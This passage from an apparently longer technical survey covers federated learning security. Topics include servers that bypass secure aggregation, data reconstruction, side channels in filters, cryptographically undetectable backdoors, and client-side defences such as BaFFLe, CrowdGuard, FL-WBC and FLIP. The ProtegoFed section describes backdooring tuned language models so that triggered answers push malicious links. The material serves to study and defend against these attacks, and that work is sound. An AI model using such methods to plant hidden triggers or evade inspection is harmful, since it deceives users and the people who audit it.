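The share for ImageNet rose to 58% with 3,000 neurons. The server can target one client in one round and train honestly with the other clients, so the shared model still performs well.

The attack needs access to individual updates. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the updates from 20 batches of digits, the share of recovered images fell from 54% to 2%. So secure aggregation over even a modest number of clients should prevent most of the damage, as long as the server can't bypass it.

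Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed how a server can get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. The target gets the real model, while the others get one that produces an update of zero whatever data they train on. In the example with three clients, the updates become 7, 0 and 0, so when the masks cancel, the sum is client 1's update. This works with any number of clients and even with perfect cryptography, because the protocol still adds the updates correctly.

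The usual remedy is for clients to check that they all received the same model, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends. Ten hospitals can do this by comparing short fingerprints of their copies of the file. Phones normally communicate only through the server, so they would need a public record that the server can't alter for each phone separately.

### Clients that inspect the model

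Later research suggests that a curious server is less dangerous than it first seemed. *On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that data reconstruction is a limited threat to practical systems, because the attacks work poorly when clients train in the usual way. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) examined the common method of searching for an image that would produce the observed update. It found that a server that follows the rules probably can't use this method to reconstruct images from modern, well-tuned image models, even when the client trains on one image at a time.

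Most of the debate about servers that break the rules is over whether clients would notice. Some attacks insert an extra layer into the model. Wang and Li (2025) observe in *Hear No Evil* that standard software either reports an error or ignores the layer when a client loads the model file, so the attack can fail even if nobody is looking for it. Another attack, SEER, trains the altered weights instead of setting them by hand, and can recover an image from a batch of 512. But it depends on batch normalisation, which many newer networks no longer use, and on clients that take only one training step per round. Wang and Li conclude that no such attack is both effective and hard to detect under realistic conditions.

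Training for several steps doesn't stop every attack, however. In tests by Boenisch and colleagues, the server recovered about half of the images from clients that had five batches of 20 digits each, whether the clients went through the data once or five times.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) tested four recent attacks that were supposed to be stealthy, including SEER, and found that clients can detect them. Clients look for weights that ordinary training would almost never produce, such as the identical weights that one kind of attack gives every neuron in a layer. They also look for unusual changes in the loss and the updates. The method assumes that each client has kept its own trained model from the last round it joined. A hospital can easily do that, but a phone that takes part only once has no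 earlier model to compare with the new one.

New attacks continued to appear in 2026. In *ARES* (2026), the server again manipulates the model to recover training samples. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) extends data recovery to the federated tuning of language models, and *No More Guessing* (2026) presents another data-recovery attack, which it calls verifiable. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (November 2026) acknowledges that a malicious server can extract far more than a curious one, but notes that clients may expose a malicious server by inspecting the model.

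The evidence therefore supports checking the model more than refusing to join, but someone independent of the server has to do the checking. Hospitals can write or commission their own software, whereas the company that runs the server for a phone keyboard usually also writes the app.

Other clients can be a threat too. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), an honest-but-curious client reconstructs other clients' text from the combined updates. Secure aggregation can't prevent this, because it is designed to reveal the combined update.

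### What a filter gives away

A filter can leak data even when the server is honest and keeps every sample secret. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed this first with deduplication, which removes repeated samples before training. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain photograph is in a training set can submit a copy of it with a wrong label. If the original is there, a filter that deletes all duplicates removes both, so the model learns the wrong label only if the original is absent. The attacker then checks whether the trained model gives the photograph that label.

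On CIFAR-10, this method identified 98% of the photographs in the data, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Without deduplication, the best attack in the comparison identified 6%.

Defences against poisoning can leak information about clients in the same way. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, reduces the influence of clients whose updates are very similar, because one attacker posing as several clients tends to send such updates. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on a face recogniser with five clients, each holding 90 photographs, mostly of one person. An attacker joined with other photographs of the person they were looking for. If that person's client had joined the training, the two sent similar updates and FoolsGold reduced the influence of both. The model then stopped improving on the attacker's photographs, so the attacker could infer that the person's client was taking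 part.

The attacker correctly judged whether the client was taking part 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% without using the filter and 50% by random guessing. The federation was very small, and the attacker already had pictures of the target. Among thousands of clients, many honest ones might have similar data, which would make the signal harder to interpret.

Filters can also invalidate a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one person's sample changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. (This $\epsilon$ is a privacy parameter, not the share of poison in earlier formulas.) A training program can achieve this by limiting each sample's influence and adding noise. But if the collection contains 256 near-copies of a photograph, the presence of that photograph can determine whether the filter removes them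 all. Debenedetti and colleagues ran a program with a nominal $\epsilon$ of 1 on deduplicated data and found that the whole system's $\epsilon$ was at least 7.5, which raises the factor from about 2.7 to at least 1,800.

The leak arises because the filter's treatment of one person's data depends on another's, so it would remain if the clients did the comparing instead of the server. A fixed rule applied to each sample separately avoids this leak but can't detect a group of suspiciously similar samples. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because models memorise repeated samples much more readily, so the privacy risk is greater without it.

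### Backdoors planted by the trainer

A dishonest server can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) notes that secure aggregation hides the clients' individual updates but still lets the server change the final model. In its experiments on question-answering systems, the server also extracted information about the clients' data from the combined updates, which helped it plant the backdoor.

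Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that it can be practically impossible for clients to find such a backdoor by examining the model. They considered a customer who pays an outside service to train a classifier. The service keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer by altering an input very slightly. Their two constructions hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

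The first uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The service adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a validly signed message. If it is, the model gives the answer the service wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A customer who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original model. The proof therefore assumes only that unforgeable signatures exist, and it applies to any classifier. However, a customer who can read the model's parameters might find the added component.

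The second construction stays hidden even from a customer who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, in which the input passes through many randomly chosen wave functions and only the final layer is trained. The service chooses these functions with a secret pattern instead of at random, then trains honestly on clean data. To detect the pattern, the customer would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers assume that this is infeasible, because an efficient solution would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids of points that they have long believed to be hard. A similar construction for a network with one hidden layer relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables.

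Checking the training data doesn't help against the second construction, because the data contain no poison. The result matters for federated learning because the server normally chooses the model's initial random parameters. But the proof requires the random part to stay fixed, whereas clients usually train every layer. The proof also doesn't show that a server could hide a backdoor in a large modern network from clients who can read all its parameters. The signature construction does cover large networks, but it mainly threatens people who use a model through a website or an app and never see its parameters.

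Customers may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical rule. Few practical tasks are known to meet that condition.

### The price of noise

Contributors who don't trust the server at all can add random noise to their data before sending it. If the noise alone is enough to guarantee differential privacy, the method is called local differential privacy. Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that this method gives malicious contributors much more influence over the result than they would have with a trusted server.

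The simplest form is randomised response. Each person has a true answer of 0 or 1 and reports it correctly with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{1+e^{\epsilon}}$$

and otherwise reports the opposite. With a privacy parameter of 0.5, $p$ is about 0.62. Nobody can be sure of one person's answer, but the server knows how often people report the opposite and can correct for it. If $r$ is the share of reports that are 1, its estimate of the true share is

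$$\frac{r-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

Suppose 10,000 people take part and the true answer is 0 for all of them. On average, 37.75% report 1 because of the noise, and the estimate is 0. Now suppose that 500 of them are malicious and always report 1. The other 9,500 people produce about 3,587 reports of 1, which makes 4,087 in total. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.4087-0.3775}{0.2449}\approx 12.7\%$$

If the same 500 people lied to a trusted server that collects true answers, the estimate would be only 5%. The estimate is higher with noisy reports because the server has to magnify small differences in the reports to undo the noise, which also magnifies the effect of the false reports. If the attackers added the required noise to their false answers, the estimate would again be 5% on average. But the server can't tell whether someone has skipped the noise, because more than a third of the honest people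 also report 1.

More privacy gives the attackers more influence. In general, a share $m/n$ of malicious contributors shifts this estimate by

$$\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon}-1}$$

The same 500 people shift it by 5.8 percentage points with a privacy parameter of 2 and by 52.5 points with a parameter of 0.1. Cheu and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every locally private method in which each person sends a single report without further exchanges, not just randomised response, and that it gets worse when there are many possible answers. They also found that methods with equal accuracy among honest people can differ greatly in how well they resist manipulation, so an operator shouldn't choose one on accuracy alone.

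Local noise also makes results less accurate when no one is attacking. In the example without attackers, the estimate would typically be wrong by about two percentage points. A trusted server could collect the true answers and add noise only to the published total. With the same privacy parameter, its typical error would be about 0.03 points, but people would have to let it see their answers.

The same problem arises when clients add noise to model updates. The noise makes honest updates differ more from one another, so attacks like the one in *A Little Is Enough*, which keep malicious updates within the normal variation, can deviate further without standing out. A malicious client can leave out the noise and use the full range of that variation to push the model in one direction.

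### Why a central defender may still be better

Distrust is harmful partly because it can stop the server from comparing contributions, which is often the easiest way to recognise poison. For example, a server that sees the records of ten hospitals can check whether the same strange record appears in all of them, which a hospital that sees only its own records can't do.

A server that keeps the data can also correct its mistakes. If a source turns out a year later to be malicious, the server can delete everything from that source and retrain. It can also restore samples that its filter wrongly removed. With secure aggregation, the server can return to an earlier version of the model, but it can't isolate one client's contribution and subtract it. Noise that clients add locally is also permanent, because the server never had the true answers.

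Contributors also know who runs the server, while an attacker among a million phones may be impossible to identify. Contributors can demand a contract, an outside audit or access to the filter's records, and in some places the operator has legal duties. These controls work less well against misconduct that leaves no evidence, such as the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues. An auditor would have to watch the training, including the choice of random numbers, because examining the finished model might reveal nothing.

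The value of these advantages depends on how much power contributors have over the operator. Ten hospitals that can appoint, inspect and replace the operator have good reason to let it read their updates, especially since one malicious member could do so much damage. By contrast, a phone owner can usually only switch the feature off.

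## Clients that vote on the shared model or repair it, 2019 to 2026

A federated server usually has no data to test a model on, but its clients do. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, proposed that clients test one another's contributions on their own data so that the server can give suspicious ones less weight. Later methods changed who votes and what evidence the voters use. Other researchers asked clients to repair an already poisoned shared model during their own training.

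### Testing small groups of updates

Sending every update to every client would take too much data traffic, so Zhao and colleagues test the updates in groups. In each round, the server

1. divides the updates into groups at random and averages each group into a sub-model;
2. sends each sub-model to several clients whose updates are not in it;
3. asks those clients which classes of their own samples it classifies correctly;
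4. lowers the weight of any sub-model that they complain about.

In a typical set-up, 50 clients produce ten sub-models of five updates each, and three clients test each sub-model.

The testers answer only yes or no for each class. If they reported the number of correct answers instead, a malicious tester could give a poisoned sub-model an enormous score. When $r$ of the $e$ testers complain, the sub-model's weight becomes

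$$c=v\,\max\left(0,\ 1-\left(\frac{2(r-1)}{e-2}\right)^2\right)$$

where $v$ is the weight after a single complaint, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.5. With six testers, one complaint reduces the weight to 0.5, two reduce it to 0.375, and three remove the sub-model. With three testers, two complaints are enough to remove it. In one test, halving the weight of a poisoned sub-model reduced the attack success rate to about 15%.

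Malicious testers can approve a poisoned sub-model or reject an honest one. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, with ten malicious clients among 100 and three testers per sub-model, about 0.03% of sub-models would contain a poisoned update and have only malicious testers. Removing an honest sub-model is easier because it takes only two malicious testers, and about 3% of sub-models would have at least two. Such a removal wastes honest clients' work but doesn't let poisoned updates into the shared model.

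A client without photographs of cars can't test whether a sub-model recognises cars. Each client therefore reports to the server which classes it has enough samples of, and the server uses these reports to choose testers. The reports reveal what kind of data each client holds. A hospital, for example, would in effect be disclosing which diseases its patients have.

The method works best against model replacement, which relies on an enlarged update. If the attacker enlarges its update to outweigh nine honest ones but is placed in a group of five, the update is too strong, and the sub-model also misclassifies ordinary images. Zhao and colleagues argue that an attacker who enlarges the update less will fail. But the patient attack in *BackFed* still succeeded about half the time when the server limited the length of every update.

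### Voting on the combined model

Testing sub-models exposes averages of only a few updates, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), clients judge only the combined model, so the server never has to see an individual update.

In each round, the server picks ten clients at random and sends them the new model along with about 20 earlier models it accepted. For each class, a client counts how many of its samples from that class the model assigns to other classes, and how many samples from other classes the model assigns to it. The client then compares the latest change in these errors with the changes between earlier models. For example, if each new model has usually changed a client's number of misclassified cars by one or two, and the latest one adds ten, the client votes to reject it. If enough clients vote to reject the new model,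 the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

The voters can detect a backdoor without having seen its trigger. In the tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. No voter had such a picture, but they detected the backdoor by its side effects on other images.

The results depend on how many earlier models the clients use for comparison. The table gives the results when only clients vote, with ranges for three ways of dividing the data between clients and server.

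| Earlier models | Attacks missed, CIFAR-10 | False-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Attacks missed, FEMNIST |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0–10% | 0.7–2.1% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2.1% | 0–10% |

Andreina and colleagues report 100% detection with fewer than 5% false positives, which holds when the check uses 20 earlier models. They chose 20 after seeing these results, and each run contained only a few attacks, so a new federation shouldn't expect the same figures without tuning. Voting clearly did better than a server working alone with its own small dataset. On CIFAR-10, such a server also caught every attack when it used 20 earlier models, but it wrongly rejected 11 to 19% of the clean models.

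Clients' data also made it harder for an attacker to prepare for the test, because the attacker can't make the model behave well on images it has never seen. Andreina and colleagues built an attack that adjusts its update until the model passes the same check on the attacker's own data. The clients missed 11% of these attacks in one of the three data divisions and none in the other two, while the server alone missed 33% in two of the three.

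Choosing how many votes should reject a model is difficult, because honest clients also make mistakes. In the worst case that Andreina and colleagues observed, only half of the voters recognised an adapted attack. If three of ten voters are malicious, the server must require at least four votes to reject a model, or those three could reject every honest model. In the worst case, three or four of the seven honest voters would recognise the attack, so even a threshold of four may be too high. Andreina and colleagues likewise estimate that the method tolerates about three malicious voters in ten. Their experiments mostly used a threshold of five votes and an attacker with a single client, so they provide little evidence about malicious voters who coordinate.

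A rejection also doesn't identify the attacker, so the same client can try again later. The server also loses the honest updates from the rejected round. If two rounds in three included an attacker, as in the main tests in *BackFed*, even a perfect vote would discard two thirds of the training.

### Looking inside each model

Both methods check only the model's predictions. An attacker can train a backdoored model to match an honest one's predictions on ordinary images, but the model must still compute something different to recognise the trigger. *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) looks for that difference in the outputs of the network's hidden layers.

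Every client in the round votes on every other client's model. The models arrive in a secure enclave on the voter's machine, so the voter can test them but can't read them. The server's code also runs in an enclave, which clients can verify before they send anything.

For each of the voter's samples and each layer, the enclave measures how far a client's model has moved from the shared model and divides this by how far the voter's own model has moved. The score for a ratio $q$ is $(q-1)^2$, made negative if $q$ is below 1. Suppose the voter's own model has moved by 2.0, another honest model by 2.2 and a backdoored one by 3.0. The ratios are 1.1 and 1.5, and the scores are 0.01 and 0.25. The backdoored model has moved only about a third further than the other honest one, but its score is 25 times as high.

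The enclave averages the scores for each class and compresses them to one number per model. If none of the models are poisoned, these numbers should be spread similarly above and below their median. When statistical tests show that they aren't, the enclave divides the models into two groups, marks the smaller one as poisoned and tests the rest again. Repeating the test helps when several attackers plant different backdoors, because the poisoned models might not all end up in one group.

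An enclave guarantees that the right program ran, but a malicious client can still produce a false vote by giving that program false data. The server therefore sorts the lists of votes into two groups of similar lists, keeps the larger group, and adopts the most common list in it. This works better than counting votes for each model separately. With separate counts, if 49 of 100 clients are malicious and approve a poisoned model, a mistake by one honest client would produce a tie.

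Rieger and colleagues report that the method separated honest and poisoned models without error in almost all their tests, including one with 49 malicious clients among 100. The exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when the method accepted every model, but the backdoor had no effect that early. They also tested attackers who kept their models close to the shared model or imitated the hidden outputs of an honest one. When these attackers hid well enough to escape detection, the backdoor became too weak to survive averaging.

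Rieger and colleagues' retests of the older voting methods are useful because few other researchers have attacked these defences. In one round with nine malicious clients among 20, the backdoor worked 80% of the time without a defence and 100% of the time under Zhao and colleagues' method. In a separate experiment, it worked 80% of the time under BaFFLe. The attack had left ordinary answers almost unchanged, so the voters had little to notice. If the BaFFLe experiment also had 45% malicious clients, that was more than BaFFLe was designed to handle, and the result may overstate its weakness. Rieger and colleagues were also testing competitors of their own method, CrowdGuard, and nobody outside the team designed an attack on it for these experiments.

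### Neighbours without a server

Some groups train without a server. Each participant, or node, exchanges models with a few neighbours and averages what it receives. Each node therefore has few models to compare, so rules such as Krum work less well. But an attacker has to send its model to all its neighbours, and they can exchange information about it.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ARGUS. When a node receives a model, it searches for a small pattern that, when added to the node's own images, makes the model give them a particular label. If it finds a pattern that works often enough, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they found one too, and rejects the model only if enough of them found a similar pattern.

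The comparison is necessary because honest models also produce such patterns. A node whose photographs are mostly of cats will send a model that tends to answer "cat", and a small change to an image may be enough to produce that answer, which looks like a backdoor to a neighbour. Neighbours with different data find different, scattered patterns for this bias, but a real trigger leads them all to the same part of the image. On CIFAR-10, ARGUS treats two patterns as the same if their similarity score is at least 0.42. Biswas and colleagues calculated this threshold from simulated random patterns, without training data.

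In a test with two attackers among 16 nodes whose data differed strongly, rejecting every model in which a node found a pattern removed 82% of all models, and accuracy fell 13 points below that of an ideal defence that knew the attackers. With the comparison, ARGUS rejected 14%, close to the actual share of attackers. The attack success rate was 7%, compared with 78% without a defence and 18% with Multi-Krum. Accuracy was 45.6%, less than three points below that of the ideal defence. On handwriting, ARGUS and Multi-Krum both stopped the attack completely, and Multi-Krum was slightly more accurate.

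A malicious neighbour can shield another attacker by claiming to have found nothing, or frame an honest node by confirming a false alarm. If up to $a$ of the sender's neighbours may be malicious, ARGUS must require at least $a+1$ confirmations to rule out framing. It also needs at least $a+1$ honest neighbours besides the node that asks. The sender therefore needs at least $2a+2$ neighbours, or four if one may be malicious. In the main experiments each node had only three, so the protection against framing depended partly on malicious neighbours sending random patterns, which rarely match.

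ARGUS also searches only for small patches, so it wouldn't recognise a backdoor triggered by a feature of the scene, such as the striped background in the BaFFLe tests. Biswas and colleagues leave such triggers as an open problem.

### Why an attack can outlast the attacker

Voting is meant to keep poison out of the shared model. Sun, Li and colleagues studied what happens after it gets in (*FL-WBC*, 2021). In their first experiments, ten clients took part in each round, and up to five of them tried to make the model misclassify a chosen image. With five attackers, neither the median nor the trimmed mean stopped the attack. The model also kept making the error through many rounds of honest training after the attackers had left.

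To explain this, Sun and colleagues defined the *attack effect on parameters*. Let $w_t$ be the shared model's parameters after round $t$, and let $\tilde w_t$ be the parameters it would have had if the malicious clients had always trained honestly. The attack effect is the difference:

$$\delta_t=\tilde w_t-w_t$$

Nobody can measure this in a real federation, because the malicious clients' training without the attack never took place. In a simulation, researchers can run that training twice, once with the attack and once without it.

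Now let an honest client take one training step from each version of the model, using the same samples. Each step subtracts $\eta\nabla f$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla f$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The two versions move closer together only if their gradients differ. The Hessian $H$, a table of the second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes when the parameters change. For a small attack effect, the difference between the two gradients is approximately $H\delta$, so after the step

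$$\delta_{\text{new}}\approx\delta-\eta H\delta=(I-\eta H)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Over a whole round without attackers, the server averages the results of several steps on each of $K$ clients. If all clients have equal weight, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\delta_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k\in S_t}\left[\prod_i\left(I-\eta H^k_{t,i}\right)\right]\hat\delta_{t-1}$$

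where $H^k_{t,i}$ is the Hessian on client $k$ at step $i$ of its training.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the attack effect is (0.5, 0.5). The step size is 0.1, and the Hessian multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by 0. Each step of honest training then multiplies the first number by 0.6 and leaves the second unchanged. After one step the effect is (0.3, 0.5), and after ten it is about (0.003, 0.5). Honest training has almost erased the attack from the first parameter but hasn't reduced it in the second.

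The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero. If the attack effect $\delta$ lies in the kernel of the honest clients' Hessians $H$, then $H\delta=0$ and the effect doesn't change, however many rounds follow. Such changes to the model don't affect training on honest data. The honest clients' data doesn't include the chosen image, so nothing in it would push the model back.

Sun and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring the size of $H\delta$ after each of ten attacks on a model that classifies clothing. It was 3.56 after the first attack, which wore off quickly, and at most 0.07 after each of the other nine, which lasted.

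The server has no access to the kernel, because the Hessian depends on each client's samples and on versions of the model that exist only during local training. Sun and colleagues conclude that server-side defences can't efficiently remove an attack already in the model. This is slightly too strong, since a server with a trusted clean dataset could compute a Hessian from that. But the server would then treat any parameter its own samples don't need as unused, even if a client such as a children's hospital needs it.

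### Adding noise only where honest training is flat

Sun and colleagues' defence, also called FL-WBC, for "white blood cell", adds random noise in the directions where an attack effect can persist. A full Hessian is far too large to compute, because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. The client instead looks at how much each parameter's change differs from one training step to the next. A small difference suggests a small entry on the Hessian's diagonal. During local training, the client

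1. takes an ordinary training step and records how much each parameter changed;
2. subtracts the change from the step before and divides by the step size;
3. draws a random number for each parameter, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$;
4. if the result of the subtraction and division is no larger than the random number, ignoring signs, adds the random number times the step size to the parameter.

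Suppose the step size is 0.01. One parameter changed by 0.010 in the previous step and by 0.002 in this one. The absolute difference divided by the step size is 0.8. If the random number is 0.3, the client leaves this parameter alone. Another parameter changed by 0.0010 and then by 0.0008, so the same calculation gives 0.02. If its random number is −0.3, the client lowers it by 0.003.

The noise alters parameters that honest training leaves unchanged, which disturbs the values the attack depends on, while the parameters that honest data determine stay mostly intact. It doesn't restore the parameters the model would have had without the attack. The client only has to store two earlier copies of the model.

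In the main tests, each round had a 10% chance of being an attack round, which had five malicious and five honest clients. The other rounds had ten honest clients. Sun and colleagues counted how many rounds it took after an attack for the model's confidence in the wrong label to fall below 50%. The table gives results for one targeted image, for clothing and CIFAR-10 together.

| Defence | Clients with similar data | Clients with differing data |
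|---|---:|---:|
| Median or trimmed mean | more than 10 rounds | more than 10 rounds |
| Noise on all parameters, accuracy loss under 5% | more than 5 rounds | more than 10 rounds |
| FL-WBC, accuracy loss under 5% | 1 round | at most 5 rounds |

The trimmed mean failed even when the server discarded 80% of the values for each parameter. Combining the median with FL-WBC gave the same recovery times as FL-WBC alone and reduced accuracy by less than 7%. Clients with differing data recovered more slowly because each had only a few classes, so their training left more parameters unused. They could recover within two rounds, but lost up to 15% in accuracy. The phrase "nearly no accuracy drop" in the paper's abstract understates these losses.

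In these tests, nine rounds in ten contained no attacker and every honest client ran the defence, so the results show recovery during pauses in the attack. They give less reason for confidence against an attacker who takes part in every round. The experiments also used chosen images rather than triggers, though the formula for the attack effect makes no assumption about the attacker's goal.

The mathematical guarantees are weaker than they sound. The "certified robustness guarantee" is a lower limit on how much the attack's effect on the parameters changes after the attack, and such a change doesn't prove that the model has stopped making the error. The proof that training still converges assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have.

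Sun and colleagues also argue that no attacker can adapt to the defence, because the noise is random and depends on data the attacker can't see. But an attacker doesn't need to predict the exact noise if the attack can withstand typical noise. Sun and colleagues showed that attackers can deliberately push an attack effect into the kernel, so this claim needed to be tested with the defence switched on.

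### Other ways to repair the model

*LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) deals with bursts of attackers, which occur because random selection sometimes puts several malicious clients in the same round even when few clients are malicious overall. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about one round in 120 will contain four or more. A server-side rule that tolerates only two or three may then fail, and the poison may persist.

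LeadFL changes the Hessian by adding a penalty, instead of noise, to each client's local training. Zhu and colleagues say that the penalty nullifies the Hessian, but by Sun and colleagues' formula, a Hessian of zero would preserve the attack effect completely. The penalty presumably reduces the factor $I-\eta H$, which determines how much of the effect survives each step. Combined with server-side defences, LeadFL often reduced the attack success rate from more than 75% to less than 10%. Zhu and colleagues also report that it loses less accuracy than other client-side defences.

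In *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022), each honest client looks for a backdoor by searching for the smallest pattern that makes the shared model mislabel its images, much as a node does in ARGUS. The client adds the pattern to its images, keeps their correct labels and trains on them. If the pattern resembles the attacker's trigger, this teaches the model to ignore the trigger. The server then averages the updates as usual. The training also makes the model less confident on images with the trigger, so the finished model gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold (40% for CIFAR-10).

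The table gives results for an attack in which four of the ten clients in every round were malicious.

| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, clothing | Accuracy, clothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84.7% | 77.8% | 100% | 80.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 91.8% | 75.2% | 100% | 84.6% |
| FLTrust | 68.7% | 74.9% | 35.4% | 74.6% |
| Krum | 18.8% | 40.3% | 20.0% | 73.2% |
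| FLIP | 22.9% | 71.3% | 17.7% | 73.0% |

In Zhang and colleagues' own results, Krum did almost as well as FLIP on clothing images, although they write that all the existing defences failed against this attack. On CIFAR-10, Krum stopped slightly more attacks than FLIP but made the model nearly useless. FLIP offers a better compromise there, though it lowers accuracy by six or seven points. When each attacker took part in only one round, FLIP had no advantage on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean reduced the attack success rate to 5.8% with 80% accuracy, compared with 7.8% and 73% for FLIP.

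FLIP is proven to make a backdoor less effective, but only for a single-layer model and a federation of one honest and one malicious client. The proof also requires the pattern that the client finds to be close enough to the real trigger, which the client cannot check. In an experiment that matched these conditions, the attack success rate fell from about 64% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues report that FLIP still worked in most cases against attackers who knew about it. They tested only fixed patches, not backdoors triggered by reflections or by a combination of ordinary objects.

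*FedDefender* (2023) has clients combine meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt well to new conditions, with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. It aims to make local training tolerate a poisoned shared model without first finding the trigger.

FL-WBC and LeadFL don't require information about what the attack looks like, so they could in principle work against triggers that FLIP's search would never find. When that search succeeds, FLIP has the advantage of training directly against the backdoor. The published results don't show which approach is better, because the attacks, the share of malicious clients and the measures of success all differ.

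### What the clients have to give

These methods differ greatly in how much computation and data transfer they need. FL-WBC adds little beyond storage. FLIP searches for patterns between ordered pairs of classes, of which there are 90 in a model with ten classes and 39,800 in one with 200. To save time, it first searches once for each target class, then works only on the most promising pairs. The earlier models that BaFFLe sends to each selected client total about 200 megabytes, or perhaps 20 with compression, which is trivial for a hospital but not for someone with a limited phone data plan.

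CrowdGuard took about 30 seconds to test 20 models in an enclave, which is short compared with training. But the number of tests grows with the square of the number of clients. Twenty clients run 380 tests in a round, while 5,000 phones would run almost 25 million. For large federations, Rieger and colleagues suggest letting only a random sample of clients vote. The sample might contain a malicious majority even if the federation doesn't, but this is very unlikely when attackers are rare.

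Giving voters better evidence also exposes more of the clients' data. BaFFLe shows voters only combined models, which they would mostly receive anyway, but a well-made backdoor can be hard to notice in a combined model. Zhao and colleagues show voters sub-models that each average a few updates, from which a curious client may learn more about the contributors. They add noise to the sub-models to limit this, but too much noise would make the test unreliable. CrowdGuard can examine every model separately because enclaves hide the models, so its privacy depends on the enclaves. Rieger and colleagues exclude attacks that extract secrets from enclaves from their analysis.

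All the methods also need honest clients with suitable data to take part, and some of these clients may have too few samples to contribute much. FLIP, for example, searches for patterns from a class only if the client has more than five images of it. A hospital has a good reason to do the extra work because it will use the model on its own patients. A phone owner gets very little in return for using battery power to protect other people, and the company that writes the app decides whether the phone does this work at all.

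All of these methods except ARGUS rely on a coordinating server, which Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume is honest. A dishonest server could ignore the votes, or show the voters a sound model and send everyone else a poisoned one. CrowdGuard makes this harder, because clients can check the program that counts their votes. Even if clients repair the model during training, the server can still alter it after the last round. A client would then have to correct its final copy with its own data, but the main experiments on FL-WBC and FLIP measured only the shared model.

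## Checking data before they leave the client, 2021 to 2026

An honest client can remove poisoned samples from its own data before they enter training, whereas clients that vote on a shared model or repair it act after poisoned data has entered training.

Companies that tune a shared language model may all have collected poison from their users or from downloaded datasets. *ProtegoFed* tested this case with 25 clients that tuned a model to answer questions. In 10% of each client's samples, the question contained a trigger and the answer ended by inviting the reader to click a malicious link. On one set of questions, the attack succeeded 98% of the time without a defence and 97% of the time with either Krum or the trimmed mean, because no client's update stood out. In a separate test, the backdoor began to appear when about 2% of the samples were poisoned.

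### Each client on its own

The simplest remedy is for each client to run a detector designed for pooled data. GraCeFul, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, calculates how each sample would change the model's parameters and groups samples that would change them in similar ways. Poisoned samples should form their own group because they all train the model to give the same answer to different questions.

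*ProtegoFed* ran GraCeFul separately on ten clients, again with 10% poisoned data. It used two language models and two triggers, one made of inserted word fragments and the other a whole sentence.

| Model and trigger | Recall | Attack success without defence | Attack success with GraCeFul |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, fragments | 48.82% | 99.80% | 86.27% |
| Llama, sentence | 47.36% | 98.92% | 91.68% |
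| Vicuna, fragments | 65.88% | 95.92% | 40.45% |
| Vicuna, sentence | 79.12% | 91.24% | 22.00% |

The published scores for the first row imply a precision of about 14%, compared with 10% for flagging samples at random. One client missed all its poisoned samples, while another flagged many clean ones. The paper attributes this to the small number of samples per client, which makes it hard to tell a real group from a chance one. But in a later test on another set of questions, GraCeFul found all the poisoned samples even though the 25 clients had only 200 samples each. A client can't easily know in advance whether local detection will work.

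### Sharing the centre of a group

ProtegoFed, the paper's own method, lets clients compare their samples without showing them to anyone. Before training begins,

1. each client calculates the gradient of every sample for one small part of the model, with 16,384 parameters;
2. it converts each gradient into frequencies, compresses the result to two numbers and groups the samples;
3. it sends the server the centre of its largest group, which is the average of the uncompressed frequencies;
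4. the server groups the clients' centres, averages those in the largest group and sends this global centre to every client;
5. each client adds the global centre to its own data as if it were one more sample, groups the samples again, and trains only on the group that contains the global centre.

For a list of numbers $g_0,\dots,g_{D-1}$, the strength of frequency $k$ is

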